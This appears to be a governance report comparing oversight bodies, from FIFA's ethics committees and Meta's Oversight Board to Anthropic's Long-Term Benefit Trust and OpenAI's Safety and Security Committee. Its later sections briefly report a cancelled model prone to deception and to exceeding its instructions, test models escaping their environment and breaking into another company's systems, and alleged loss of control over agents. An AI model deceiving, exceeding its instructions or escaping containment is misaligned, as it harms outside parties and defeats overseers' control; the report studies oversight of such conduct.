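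In 2011, amid bribery allegations against senior officials, FIFA's president, Sepp Blatter, set up an Independent Governance Committee to propose reforms. Alexandra Wrage, a Canadian lawyer who runs the anti-bribery organisation TRACE, resigned from the committee in April 2013 and called the work "the least productive project I've ever been involved in". She said that the committee had proposed fairly ordinary measures, such as publishing top officials' pay, and that FIFA had rejected many of them without explanation.

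FIFA had no need to remove Wrage, because her committee could only make recommendations. FIFA adopted some of these, including separate ethics chambers to investigate and to judge cases. In May 2015 US prosecutors charged 14 football officials and marketing executives with corruption, and Blatter soon announced that he would step down. In February 2016 FIFA's Congress approved broader reforms and elected Gianni Infantino as president.

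Three months later, in Mexico City, the Congress let FIFA's Council appoint and dismiss members of the independent committees for the next year. The Council is the group of senior officials whose conduct those committees could examine. Domenico Scala, a Swiss businessman who had chaired the audit and compliance committee since 2012, resigned the next day. He said the Council could now block an investigation into one of its members by dismissing the people in charge of it, or keep them quiet by threatening to dismiss them. He warned that the committees risked becoming "auxiliary agents of those whom they should actually supervise".

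FIFA replied that Scala had misinterpreted the decision. It said the Council needed to fill seats on new committees before the next Congress and to act quickly against members who had breached their obligations. These reasons explain the power to appoint better than the power to dismiss. FIFA could have let the Council fill empty seats and left dismissals to the Congress, or let the Council dismiss members only for misconduct that an independent judge had confirmed.

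Scala's account also warrants some caution because he and Infantino may already have been in conflict. Scala's committee had helped set Infantino's salary, and press reports described Infantino as unhappy with the offer. But such a conflict is also why an overseer who decides a president's pay needs protection from the president's allies.

A year later FIFA's leaders could replace overseers without dismissing anyone. Miguel Maduro, a former advocate general at the European Court of Justice, chaired the governance committee, which checked whether candidates for senior posts were eligible. In March 2017 the committee barred Vitaly Mutko, Russia's deputy prime minister, from standing again for the Council because FIFA's rules required political neutrality. Russia was due to host the World Cup the following year.

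The committee members' terms ended at the Congress in Bahrain in May 2017, and the Council did not nominate Maduro for another term. It also replaced the heads of both ethics chambers, Cornel Borbély and Hans-Joachim Eckert, who said that hundreds of cases were still open. Three members of Maduro's committee then resigned: former UN human rights chief Navi Pillay, law professor Joseph Weiler and corporate responsibility specialist Ron Popper.

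In September Maduro told a British parliamentary committee that FIFA's secretary general, Fatma Samoura, had travelled to see him before the Mutko decision. He said she warned him that excluding Mutko would be a disaster for the World Cup and could put Infantino's presidency at risk. Maduro, Pillay and Weiler later published their account in the Guardian under the headline *Our sin? We appeared to take our task at Fifa too seriously*.

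FIFA denied putting improper pressure on Maduro and described contact between its administration and its committees as normal. It defended its new ethics appointments, saying the appointees better reflected the geographic and gender diversity of world football. Infantino called the criticism "a storm in a teacup".

Maduro gave his account just after losing his seat, but the ruling against Mutko is on the public record and was not overturned. The committee therefore had real power and used it against a senior official. Its members had no protection when their seats came up for renewal about a year after they started. A single term of several years would have helped, as would a rule letting the committee propose its own candidates. But the Congress would still have had to elect the members, and the national associations that vote there also elect the president.

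### Three boards that their companies closed

Twitter created its Trust and Safety Council in 2016 to get advice from groups working on problems such as child abuse, harassment and suicide. On 8 December 2022, six weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, council members Eirliani Abdul Rahman, Anne Collier and Lesley Podesta resigned, saying that research showed users were becoming less safe. Four days later, shortly before the remaining members were due to meet company staff, Twitter emailed them to say that it was dissolving the council.

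In the email, Twitter said it was closing the council because that structure was not the best way to bring outside views into the company. It said it would still welcome members' ideas in smaller or individual meetings. Musk had promised in October to set up a content moderation council with widely differing views, but he did not do so.

Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, kept the name of its Safety Advisory Council but replaced the members. The council, formed in 2020, included academics, online safety specialists and streamers. According to CNBC, Twitch told all nine members in May 2024 that their contracts would end on May 31. Twitch filled the council with its "ambassadors", streamers it had already chosen to represent its community, and said the ambassadors knew its safety work first-hand.

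Active streamers may well notice problems that a professor would miss. But they also depend on Twitch for their audience and often their income, so they have more to lose by opposing it. Checking only whether the council still existed would not reveal this loss of independence.

DeepMind Health's panel of independent reviewers closed because of a reorganisation. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google owns, had set up the panel in 2016 to examine its work with British hospitals, including Streams, an app that alerts doctors to signs of kidney injury. The reviewers published annual reports, and in 2018 they pressed DeepMind to clarify its business model and its ties to Google's parent company.

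That November Google announced it would take over the Streams team. DeepMind said the panel suited a British organisation but was unlikely to be the right structure for a global effort. Neither company announced a successor panel at the time. DeepMind's explanation is plausible, since the unit the panel reviewed was disappearing. But the takeover also settled the question the reviewers had raised about DeepMind's closeness to Google, and closing the panel removed the people best placed to comment on the outcome.

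All three companies, like Google with its 2019 council, gave organisational reasons and did not need the members' agreement. A founding document could require six months' notice and let the members publish a final report, though it could not force a company to value the board's advice. DeepMind's case suggests that it should also require any part of the group that takes over the work to take over the board.

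### Meta's money and the Oversight Board

Cutting a board's budget attracts less attention than closing the board. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* lists Meta's earlier commitments to the Oversight Board as $130 million in 2020, $150 million in 2022 and, in 2024, at least $30 million a year for three years.

Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites people familiar with the matter who said Meta had told members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. These people said Meta had already cut funding significantly in 2026 and had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs. Meta had also been sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions.

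The cuts are hard to reconcile with the 2024 promise. If Meta paid at least $30 million in each of the three years, its funding must have been above that amount before a significant cut in 2026. Otherwise, Meta was paying less than it had promised, or MediaPost's summary omits some of the terms.

In May 2026 the Board's co-chair Carozza announced a funding "top-up" from Meta to secure the Board's operations through 2028 (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). He said Meta had also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases and respond publicly to the Board's recommendations. The announcement gives no amount, but MediaPost, citing Reuters, puts it at $13 million, which is less than half of one year's funding at the 2024 rate.

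A small payment can fund a board for much longer if the board shrinks. Suppose a trust holds $60 million and its board spends $30 million a year, so the money lasts two years. Adding $13 million would extend that by about five months. If the board also cut its spending to $20 million a year, the combined $73 million would last more than three and a half years. Readers can therefore learn little from "funded through 2028" about how many cases a board can hear or how many staff it can keep.

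Meta pays the Board's money into an irrevocable trust, so it cannot respond to an unwelcome ruling by taking back what it has already paid. Carozza can criticise Meta in 2027 knowing that the company cannot withdraw that year's money.

The Oversight Board's trust does not oblige Meta to pay more once the money runs out. A fund earning 4% after inflation would need $750 million to spend $30 million a year indefinitely ($30 million ÷ 0.04). Meta's reported commitments since 2020 total at least $383 million, and the Board has already spent much of that. The Board must therefore keep asking the company it judges for money, and the pressure on it grows as each funding period nears its end.

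The trust also cannot make Meta send cases or carry out rulings, which depend on Meta's separate commitments. Platformer reported that one option under discussion was to break with Meta and have the trust create a new body to do similar work for other platforms. The members might bring their experience to the new body, but it could not order Meta to restore a post unless Meta again agreed to be bound by its rulings.

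Rolling payments would make a withdrawal of funding slower and easier to see. Each year the company would pay for the third year ahead, so the trust would always hold about three years of funding. If the company stopped paying, the board could keep operating on that money while outsiders objected.

### Who votes at Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gets its power from a share, so Anthropic cannot remove that power simply by cutting funding. The problem is instead who can change the rules that govern the share. Anthropic's stock began trading on 19 November 2026, and Stokel-Walker asked that day who gets to say no when the company's mission and its commercial interests conflict.

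In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains the five classes of stock in the prospectus. The table combines his account with the text of Anthropic's filing.

| Class | Main holders | Share of general votes | Other powers and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors; has no expiry date |
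| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | Lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% in total | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None | Votes only where the law requires it |

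The founders' voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the vote. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote that share.

The founders also have votes through their Class A shares. Each owns about 240 million, or about 1.68 billion between them. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders therefore own about a tenth of the company and have about 55% of general votes if they all vote together. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) also describes two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities.

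None of these votes can directly remove a director whom the Trust has elected. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the trustees can block important decisions. They would presumably have to do so through their directors, since the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's summary of the filing.

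### Who can override or dissolve the Trust

Anthropic's charter gives the Class T share its powers, so changing the charter could weaken the Trust. Under Delaware law, the directors must normally approve a change before stockholders vote on it, and a class of stock votes separately on a change that would harm its rights. The Trust elects most of the directors and holds the only Class T share, so it should be able to stop such a change at either stage.

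loops found the same protection in the charter that applied shortly before the listing. Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as large majorities of other classes. Nothing else in that charter let stockholders override the Trust, so loops concluded that any power to dismantle it must be in the trust agreement.

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the Trust's original design. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect most directors, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would rise over time. Anthropic's counsel called this stockholder power a failsafe against the trustees' actions.

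Like the employee vote on the "designated" director, a failsafe guards against reckless trustees. But stockholders who control a failsafe can also use it to put profits ahead of the caution that the Trust is supposed to defend. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that presented Anthropic as a better model than OpenAI but still treated the investors' power to terminate the Trust as a kill switch.

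The listing changed who could overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can do so, which would put the decision mainly inside the company. Rijo reports that Class E stock disappears if its holder joins a rival, so a safety researcher who left for a competing laboratory in protest would lose their votes and any say over the Trust.

How much support the founders would need depends on the threshold and on which shares count. The thresholds in the next table are invented. Its figures are calculated as if the vote followed the general 50.1% to 49.9% split, and they do not account for the founders' own Class A shares.

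| Votes needed to dissolve the Trust | Points the founders would need from Class A | Share of Class A votes that represents |
|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 16.6 | 33% |
| 75% | 24.9 | 50% |
| 85% | 34.9 | 70% |

Outside investors could not reach any of these thresholds alone, because all the Class A stock together has only 49.9% of the vote. As long as the founders agree among themselves, they can protect the Trust from investors who think it is too cautious. The founders would also be the hardest group for the Trust to resist if they wanted to end it.

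That protection has a gap, because a disagreement among the founders could let outside investors win a decision they could never win by themselves. 凤凰网 and Lichtenberg both report that if most of the founders cannot agree, the votes attached to their share are divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. Suppose one founder has left, the other six are split three to three, and 80% of Class A votes favour dissolving the Trust. The founders' share would add 40.1 points to the 39.9 from Class A, giving the proposal 80% of the total.

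Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. If the founders' share lapsed, the Trust would no longer face a group with a built-in majority, but the ordinary shareholders would hold all the general votes. Any power those votes carry over the Trust would then pass to investors who may care mainly about returns.

Anthropic has also made provisions in case the Trust loses its special stock. According to the Reuters report in KSL, the filing says these provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtained the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. However, the trustees would no longer have the job of choosing directors who take that duty seriously.

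### The 2024 criticism

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (May 2024) argued that Anthropic was taking credit for the Trust without publishing the facts needed to judge it. He wrote that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that nobody outside could tell how easily. He did not claim to have shown that it was powerless.

The table compares his main complaints with what became public by the time of the listing.

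| Complaint in 2024 | Position after the filing |
|---|---|
| The trust agreement is secret | Answered: Rijo lists it among the exhibits to the prospectus |
| Stockholders can apparently override the Trust | Largely confirmed, but Mowshowitz identifies the founders and employees as the people who can do it |
| Anthropic mentions a "supermajority" without giving a percentage | Outsiders can now look for the threshold in the agreement itself |
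| Anthropic does not make clear which directors the Trust has elected | Answered: the Trust has four of the seven seats |
| Nothing shows that the Trust could do something stockholders dislike | Still open: no public dispute has tested it |

The Trust's rules became public only with the filing, more than three years after Anthropic first announced the Trust. Four days earlier, on 22 October 2026, Bilanz still described them as undisclosed.

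Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into Anthropic and would have a motive to remove a Trust that delayed a profitable product. The filing eases this concern by showing that their Class N stock carries no general voting rights. They still have influence as suppliers of computing power.

The Trust can choose and dismiss most of the company's directors, so calling it "powerless" goes too far. It is well protected against ordinary investors while the founders support it, but much less protected against the founders and staff acting together. This is a serious weakness in a safety overseer because the people who built a model may be the most likely to resent a delay in its release.

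Stein-Perlman also noted that a power to abolish the Trust could restrain trustees even if nobody used it. A waiting period would reduce this pressure. If a vote to dissolve the Trust took effect only after a year, the trustees could keep their powers in the meantime, explain their side in public and leave a record of the dispute.

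## Whether stable membership makes a board effective

A company can keep a board running for years, with nearly the same members, and still ignore its advice. Low turnover benefits the public only if it helps the board change what the company does.

### What counts as an effect

A board might, among other effects, lead the company to change a decision, delay a release, carry out a recommendation or avoid an incident.

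A changed decision shows a board's influence only if the company would have decided differently without the board. When Axon paused its Taser drone, many people besides the advisers who had resigned were criticising the plan. A board may also recommend something the company already meant to do.

Delayed releases are just as hard to attribute to a board. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had scored poorly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions, and calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Safety and Security Committee demanded the cancellation, agreed to it or only heard about it.

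An incident that a board prevented leaves no record, so outsiders have to count the ones that happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company averages one serious incident every two years with a poor board and half as many with a good one. If incidents happen at random, the chance of four years without one is 14% with a poor board and 37% with a good one. An outsider who began undecided would then be 73% confident that the board is good. If the outsider instead saw one incident in two years, that confidence would fall only from 50% to 45%.

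Even clear proof that a board changed something would not show that stable membership was the reason. Showing that would require a comparison with a similar board that had the same powers but more departures. Effectiveness can also cause stability, because members have more reason to stay on a board that the company listens to.

### The Oversight Board's recommendations

Meta's Oversight Board is the best example of a stable board, having lost only three of its 20 founding members in about three years. It has made more than 300 policy recommendations, and by its own account Meta has implemented about 75% of them.

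In a separate count, Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. A response can be a refusal, so this total is not evidence of results.

Meta reports twice a year on what it has done in response to the Board's recommendations, and the Board assesses those reports, partly by looking for published evidence of the changes. The Board has used separate categories for partial implementation, reported progress and work that Meta described as already under way, so the headline share of recommendations implemented depends on which categories count as implemented. Neither Meta nor the Board is a neutral judge, since a high share makes both look good.

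If the 75% applied to all 326 recommendations, Meta would have implemented about 245. If it would have implemented a third of those anyway, the Board would have caused about 163 changes, equal to half of all its recommendations. The one-third is an assumption, as nobody has published a figure for what Meta would have done without the Board.

The share also gives every recommendation the same weight, whether the board wants a clearer sentence in a rulebook or the end of a major policy, so a board could raise its share by requesting smaller changes.

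Some of the changes are specific enough to matter to users. On the Board's advice, Meta now gives people more precise notices when it removes their posts after a government reports them as illegal. Turner reports that over one year notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, and that the rate for posts restricted under local law is now close to 100%. These are Meta's own measurements, but probably no one but the Board would have pressed the company on such a narrow point.

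Meta did not consult the Board on its largest policy change of recent years. In January 2025 the company announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States, loosen its rules on hateful speech and search less actively for minor violations. That April the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and asked it to assess their effect on human rights.

The Board had experienced members when this happened, as 17 had begun a second term less than two years earlier. But its decisions are binding only on individual posts, and Meta could decide when to ask for its advice on policy. Later in 2025 the Board agreed to advise on expanding Community Notes, Meta's replacement for fact-checking, to other countries, though it had not been able to influence the decision to adopt it. The 75% figure does not reflect this, because Meta had no recommendation to reject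 when it did not ask the Board for one.

Outside critics have doubted the Board's importance from the start. The Real Facebook Oversight Board, a campaign group of academics, journalists and civil rights leaders, has treated it as cover for Meta since 2020. The Board decides at most a few dozen cases a year, of a vast number of disputed posts. Its defenders can reply that a recommendation may affect millions of posts, so Meta's record of implementing recommendations matters more than the number of rulings.

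In March 2026, Meta published a statement in which Turner calls the Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight". Meta also cut the Board's funding significantly that year, according to Platformer's sources.

### How OpenAI's committee changed in 2024

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has fewer members and more direct power. When OpenAI formed it in May 2024, Carrier Management (2024) reported that four directors would lead it: Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Altman was also the chief executive, so he was helping to review his own company's safety decisions. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

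Altman and Taylor left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined D'Angelo and Seligman as a member. O'Brien (2025) notes in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that observers saw Altman's departure as giving the committee more independence.

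Public accounts of the committee mention no departures since then. Counting only directors, it has had two departures in about ten years of combined service, or about 0.2 per year of service. That is roughly four times the rate for the Oversight Board's founders. But the committee was better off without the chief executive, because a low exit rate is desirable only if the people who stay are independent.

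### The attorneys general's conditions

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the plan because a nonprofit controlled the business. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

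Both officials agreed not to object, subject to conditions. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI keeps the committee inside the nonprofit and gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Directors deciding these matters may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The table shows the conditions that most directly affect the committee.

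| Condition in California's agreement | What is publicly known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's | Met: Kolter is the chair |
| The committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's risk thresholds | Kolter has testified to two formal requests for a delay |
| The attorney general gets advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has proposed any |
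| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year | Met in September 2026 |
| The company supplies the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs | No public sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | OpenAI does not appear to have published a first report |

Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements also made those powers harder to remove, because California can take a dispute over its agreement to court and OpenAI cannot end that agreement alone. Few other voluntary boards have rules that a public official can enforce.

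The chair, Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information its directors regularly get, and anything else they receive about safety and security. These rights are much stronger than those of most advisers. But what he learns depends on what managers tell the directors, so he may not hear about a problem that never reaches the company's board.

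OpenAI met the condition requiring a second nonprofit-only director by appointing Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, less than two months before the deadline. He observes the company's board but is not one of its directors. California's version requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which, read strictly, could mean someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025. Delaware's version requires only that two of the nonprofit's directors stay off the company's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies it.

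*OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the minimum but not that it met the intent. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards, so they are supposed to put the mission first as overseers while sharing responsibility for the business they oversee. If the committee's earlier members have all stayed, three of its five members sit on both boards.

### Two requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered in 2026, while testifying at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for more data before a final review had also delayed a model on many other occasions. He reported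 no pushback from the company.

The testimony is the best evidence that the committee affects releases, because it was given under oath and describes specific acts. But it is brief and comes from the person with the most interest in showing that the committee works. The coalition found no details of when or why the committee used its powers. Without knowing how many models the committee reviewed, an outsider can't say whether two formal requests are many or few.

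OpenAI's lack of pushback is also ambiguous. The company may respect the committee's judgement, or the delays may have been too short to hurt the business much. A harder test would be a request to hold back a profitable model that managers wanted to release at once.

### The critics' case and OpenAI's response

Not For Private Gain called the delays encouraging but doubted that the committee could do its job. All its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people for its grants and general operations, but it had no chief executive of its own.

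If the nonprofit and the company disagree about what resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, the agreement lets the nonprofit's board decide, and the company must supply them without charge. The directors could therefore address the lack of staff by insisting on more help, though they may be less inclined to do so because most of them also sit on the company's board. Borrowing staff from the company would also create a problem that research ethics committees often have, which is that their permanent staff work for the institution under review.

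In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, and in August the company announced new safeguards and slower training. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether the committee had known about earlier failures or had any part in the decisions that led up to the incident.

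The incident does not prove that the committee failed, because its best-known power is to stop releases and these models had not been released. But its remit also covers safety practices during development, so the coalition is right to ask what the committee knew.

The limits of the OpenAI committee's authority are unclear. An earlier review by Not For Private Gain noted that the attorneys general define safety and security issues to include everything the committee's members do in that role. This definition protects the committee's decisions from financial considerations, but it doesn't settle which company actions need the committee's approval. The coalition wants OpenAI to publish the contract language and the 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority.

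OpenAI has since brought in more outside expertise. Christiano joined the committee in September, and in November the company announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. These assessors could do technical work that part-time directors have no time for, provided their findings reach the committee.

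In October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They evidently did not think the existing committee provided enough oversight.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not rely on the committee either. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he had said the concessions he secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". In November 2026 he sued both the company and the nonprofit under state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without proper oversight and of obstructing his investigation. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

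Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI regularly published counts of such events, they would be a far better measure of a board's effect than counts of rare disasters. A fall from 80 events a year to 40 would be very unlikely to happen by chance, but the comparison would be fair only if OpenAI counted events the same way each year and adjusted for how much testing it did.

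These figures would fit naturally in the annual mission report. OpenAI completed its restructuring in late October 2025, so the coalition expected the first report around a year later. The agreement requires reports "at least annually" but gives no date, so the deadline for the first is somewhat open to dispute. The coalition asked that the report cover when the committee had used its powers, what staff it had and how it learned of incidents. Until OpenAI answers, most of what the public knows about the committee's work comes from Kolter's testimony.

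### Three bodies compared

The next table compares the two bodies with an advisory council, Axon's former AI Ethics Board. The Axon board's exit rate assumes that it had 12 members throughout its four years and that no one left before the nine resignations, so the true rate was probably higher.

| | Oversight Board | Safety and Security Committee | Axon's AI Ethics Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit rate per year of service | About 0.05 (founders, 2020–2023) | About 0.2 (both departures in 2024) | About 0.2 or more (nine departures at once) |
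| Legal power | Meta has agreed by contract to follow rulings on posts; advice on policy | Can halt releases, under an agreement that California can enforce | None |
| Staff | Permanent staff | None known | A university centre |
| Access to information | Case files and Meta's answers | The chair receives what the company's directors regularly receive | What Axon chose to share |
| Documented effects | About 75% of more than 300 recommendations implemented, by the Board's account | Two formal requests for delay, by the chair's account | No face recognition on body cameras in 2019; contributed to a pause of the Taser drone in 2022 |

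The committee and Axon's board have about the same exit rate, but the committee lost a chief executive it was supposed to check, while Axon's board lost most of its critics and soon disbanded.

The effects in the bottom row have no common unit. Delaying one model might matter more than making a hundred user notices clearer, or much less if the model was harmless. Axon's board had no legal power, but its success on face recognition is one of the clearest results in the table, though it did not last.

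### Why stability and power are hard to separate

A board with the legal power to block decisions could have both visible effects and low turnover, because its members have more reason to stay. Stable boards would then look more effective even if stability contributed nothing.

An invented example shows how large this illusion can be. Suppose 100 boards have legal power and 100 don't. Of those with power, 80 keep their members, and 70% of stable and unstable boards alike change an important decision. Of those without power, 30 keep their members, and the rate is 20% for both stable and unstable boards.

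| | Stable boards | Stable boards that change a decision | Unstable boards | Unstable boards that change a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With legal power | 80 | 56 | 20 | 14 |
| Without legal power | 30 | 6 | 70 | 14 |
| All boards | 110 | 62 (56%) | 90 | 28 (31%) |

Stability appears to nearly double a board's chance of success in the bottom row because that row combines boards with different amounts of power. Comparing boards with equal power corrects this, but it requires enough stable and unstable boards at each level of power.

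There are far too few real cases to show whether stable membership makes a board effective. The most useful comparison is between OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both have legal power at a leading AI company, and the combined service of each body's members is a little over ten years. Two members have left the committee, and it has had at least two known effects on releases. Five members have left the Trust, and it has had no publicly known dispute with Anthropic.

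That pattern fits the idea that stability helps, but several other differences could explain it. The committee reviews releases directly, while the trustees mainly choose directors. Kolter disclosed the delays only when he had to testify in a lawsuit. No trustee is known to have testified about the Trust's work, so the trustees may have influenced Anthropic in ways the public has not heard about.

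Boards without legal power are also hard to compare. OpenAI's council on well-being has had no reported resignations, while Axon's board ended after nine members resigned. But the council is much younger, and the two bodies advised on very different products.

Perhaps neither a board's power nor its stability matters much against commercial pressure. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, despite their different legal structures. The delays Kolter described and the cancelled Astra model suggest that companies sometimes put safety first, but they do not show what would happen if a delay threatened a company's survival.

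Following one board through a large change of members would test the effect of stable membership better than comparing boards at different companies, because the board's legal powers could stay the same. The Oversight Board may go through such a change in the spring of 2029, when its remaining founding members reach their term limit together. If Meta then implemented fewer of the Board's recommendations, and they were about as difficult as before, lost experience would be a plausible cause. But Meta has so far promised funding only through 2028, so the Board's budget and powers may change just before its members do.
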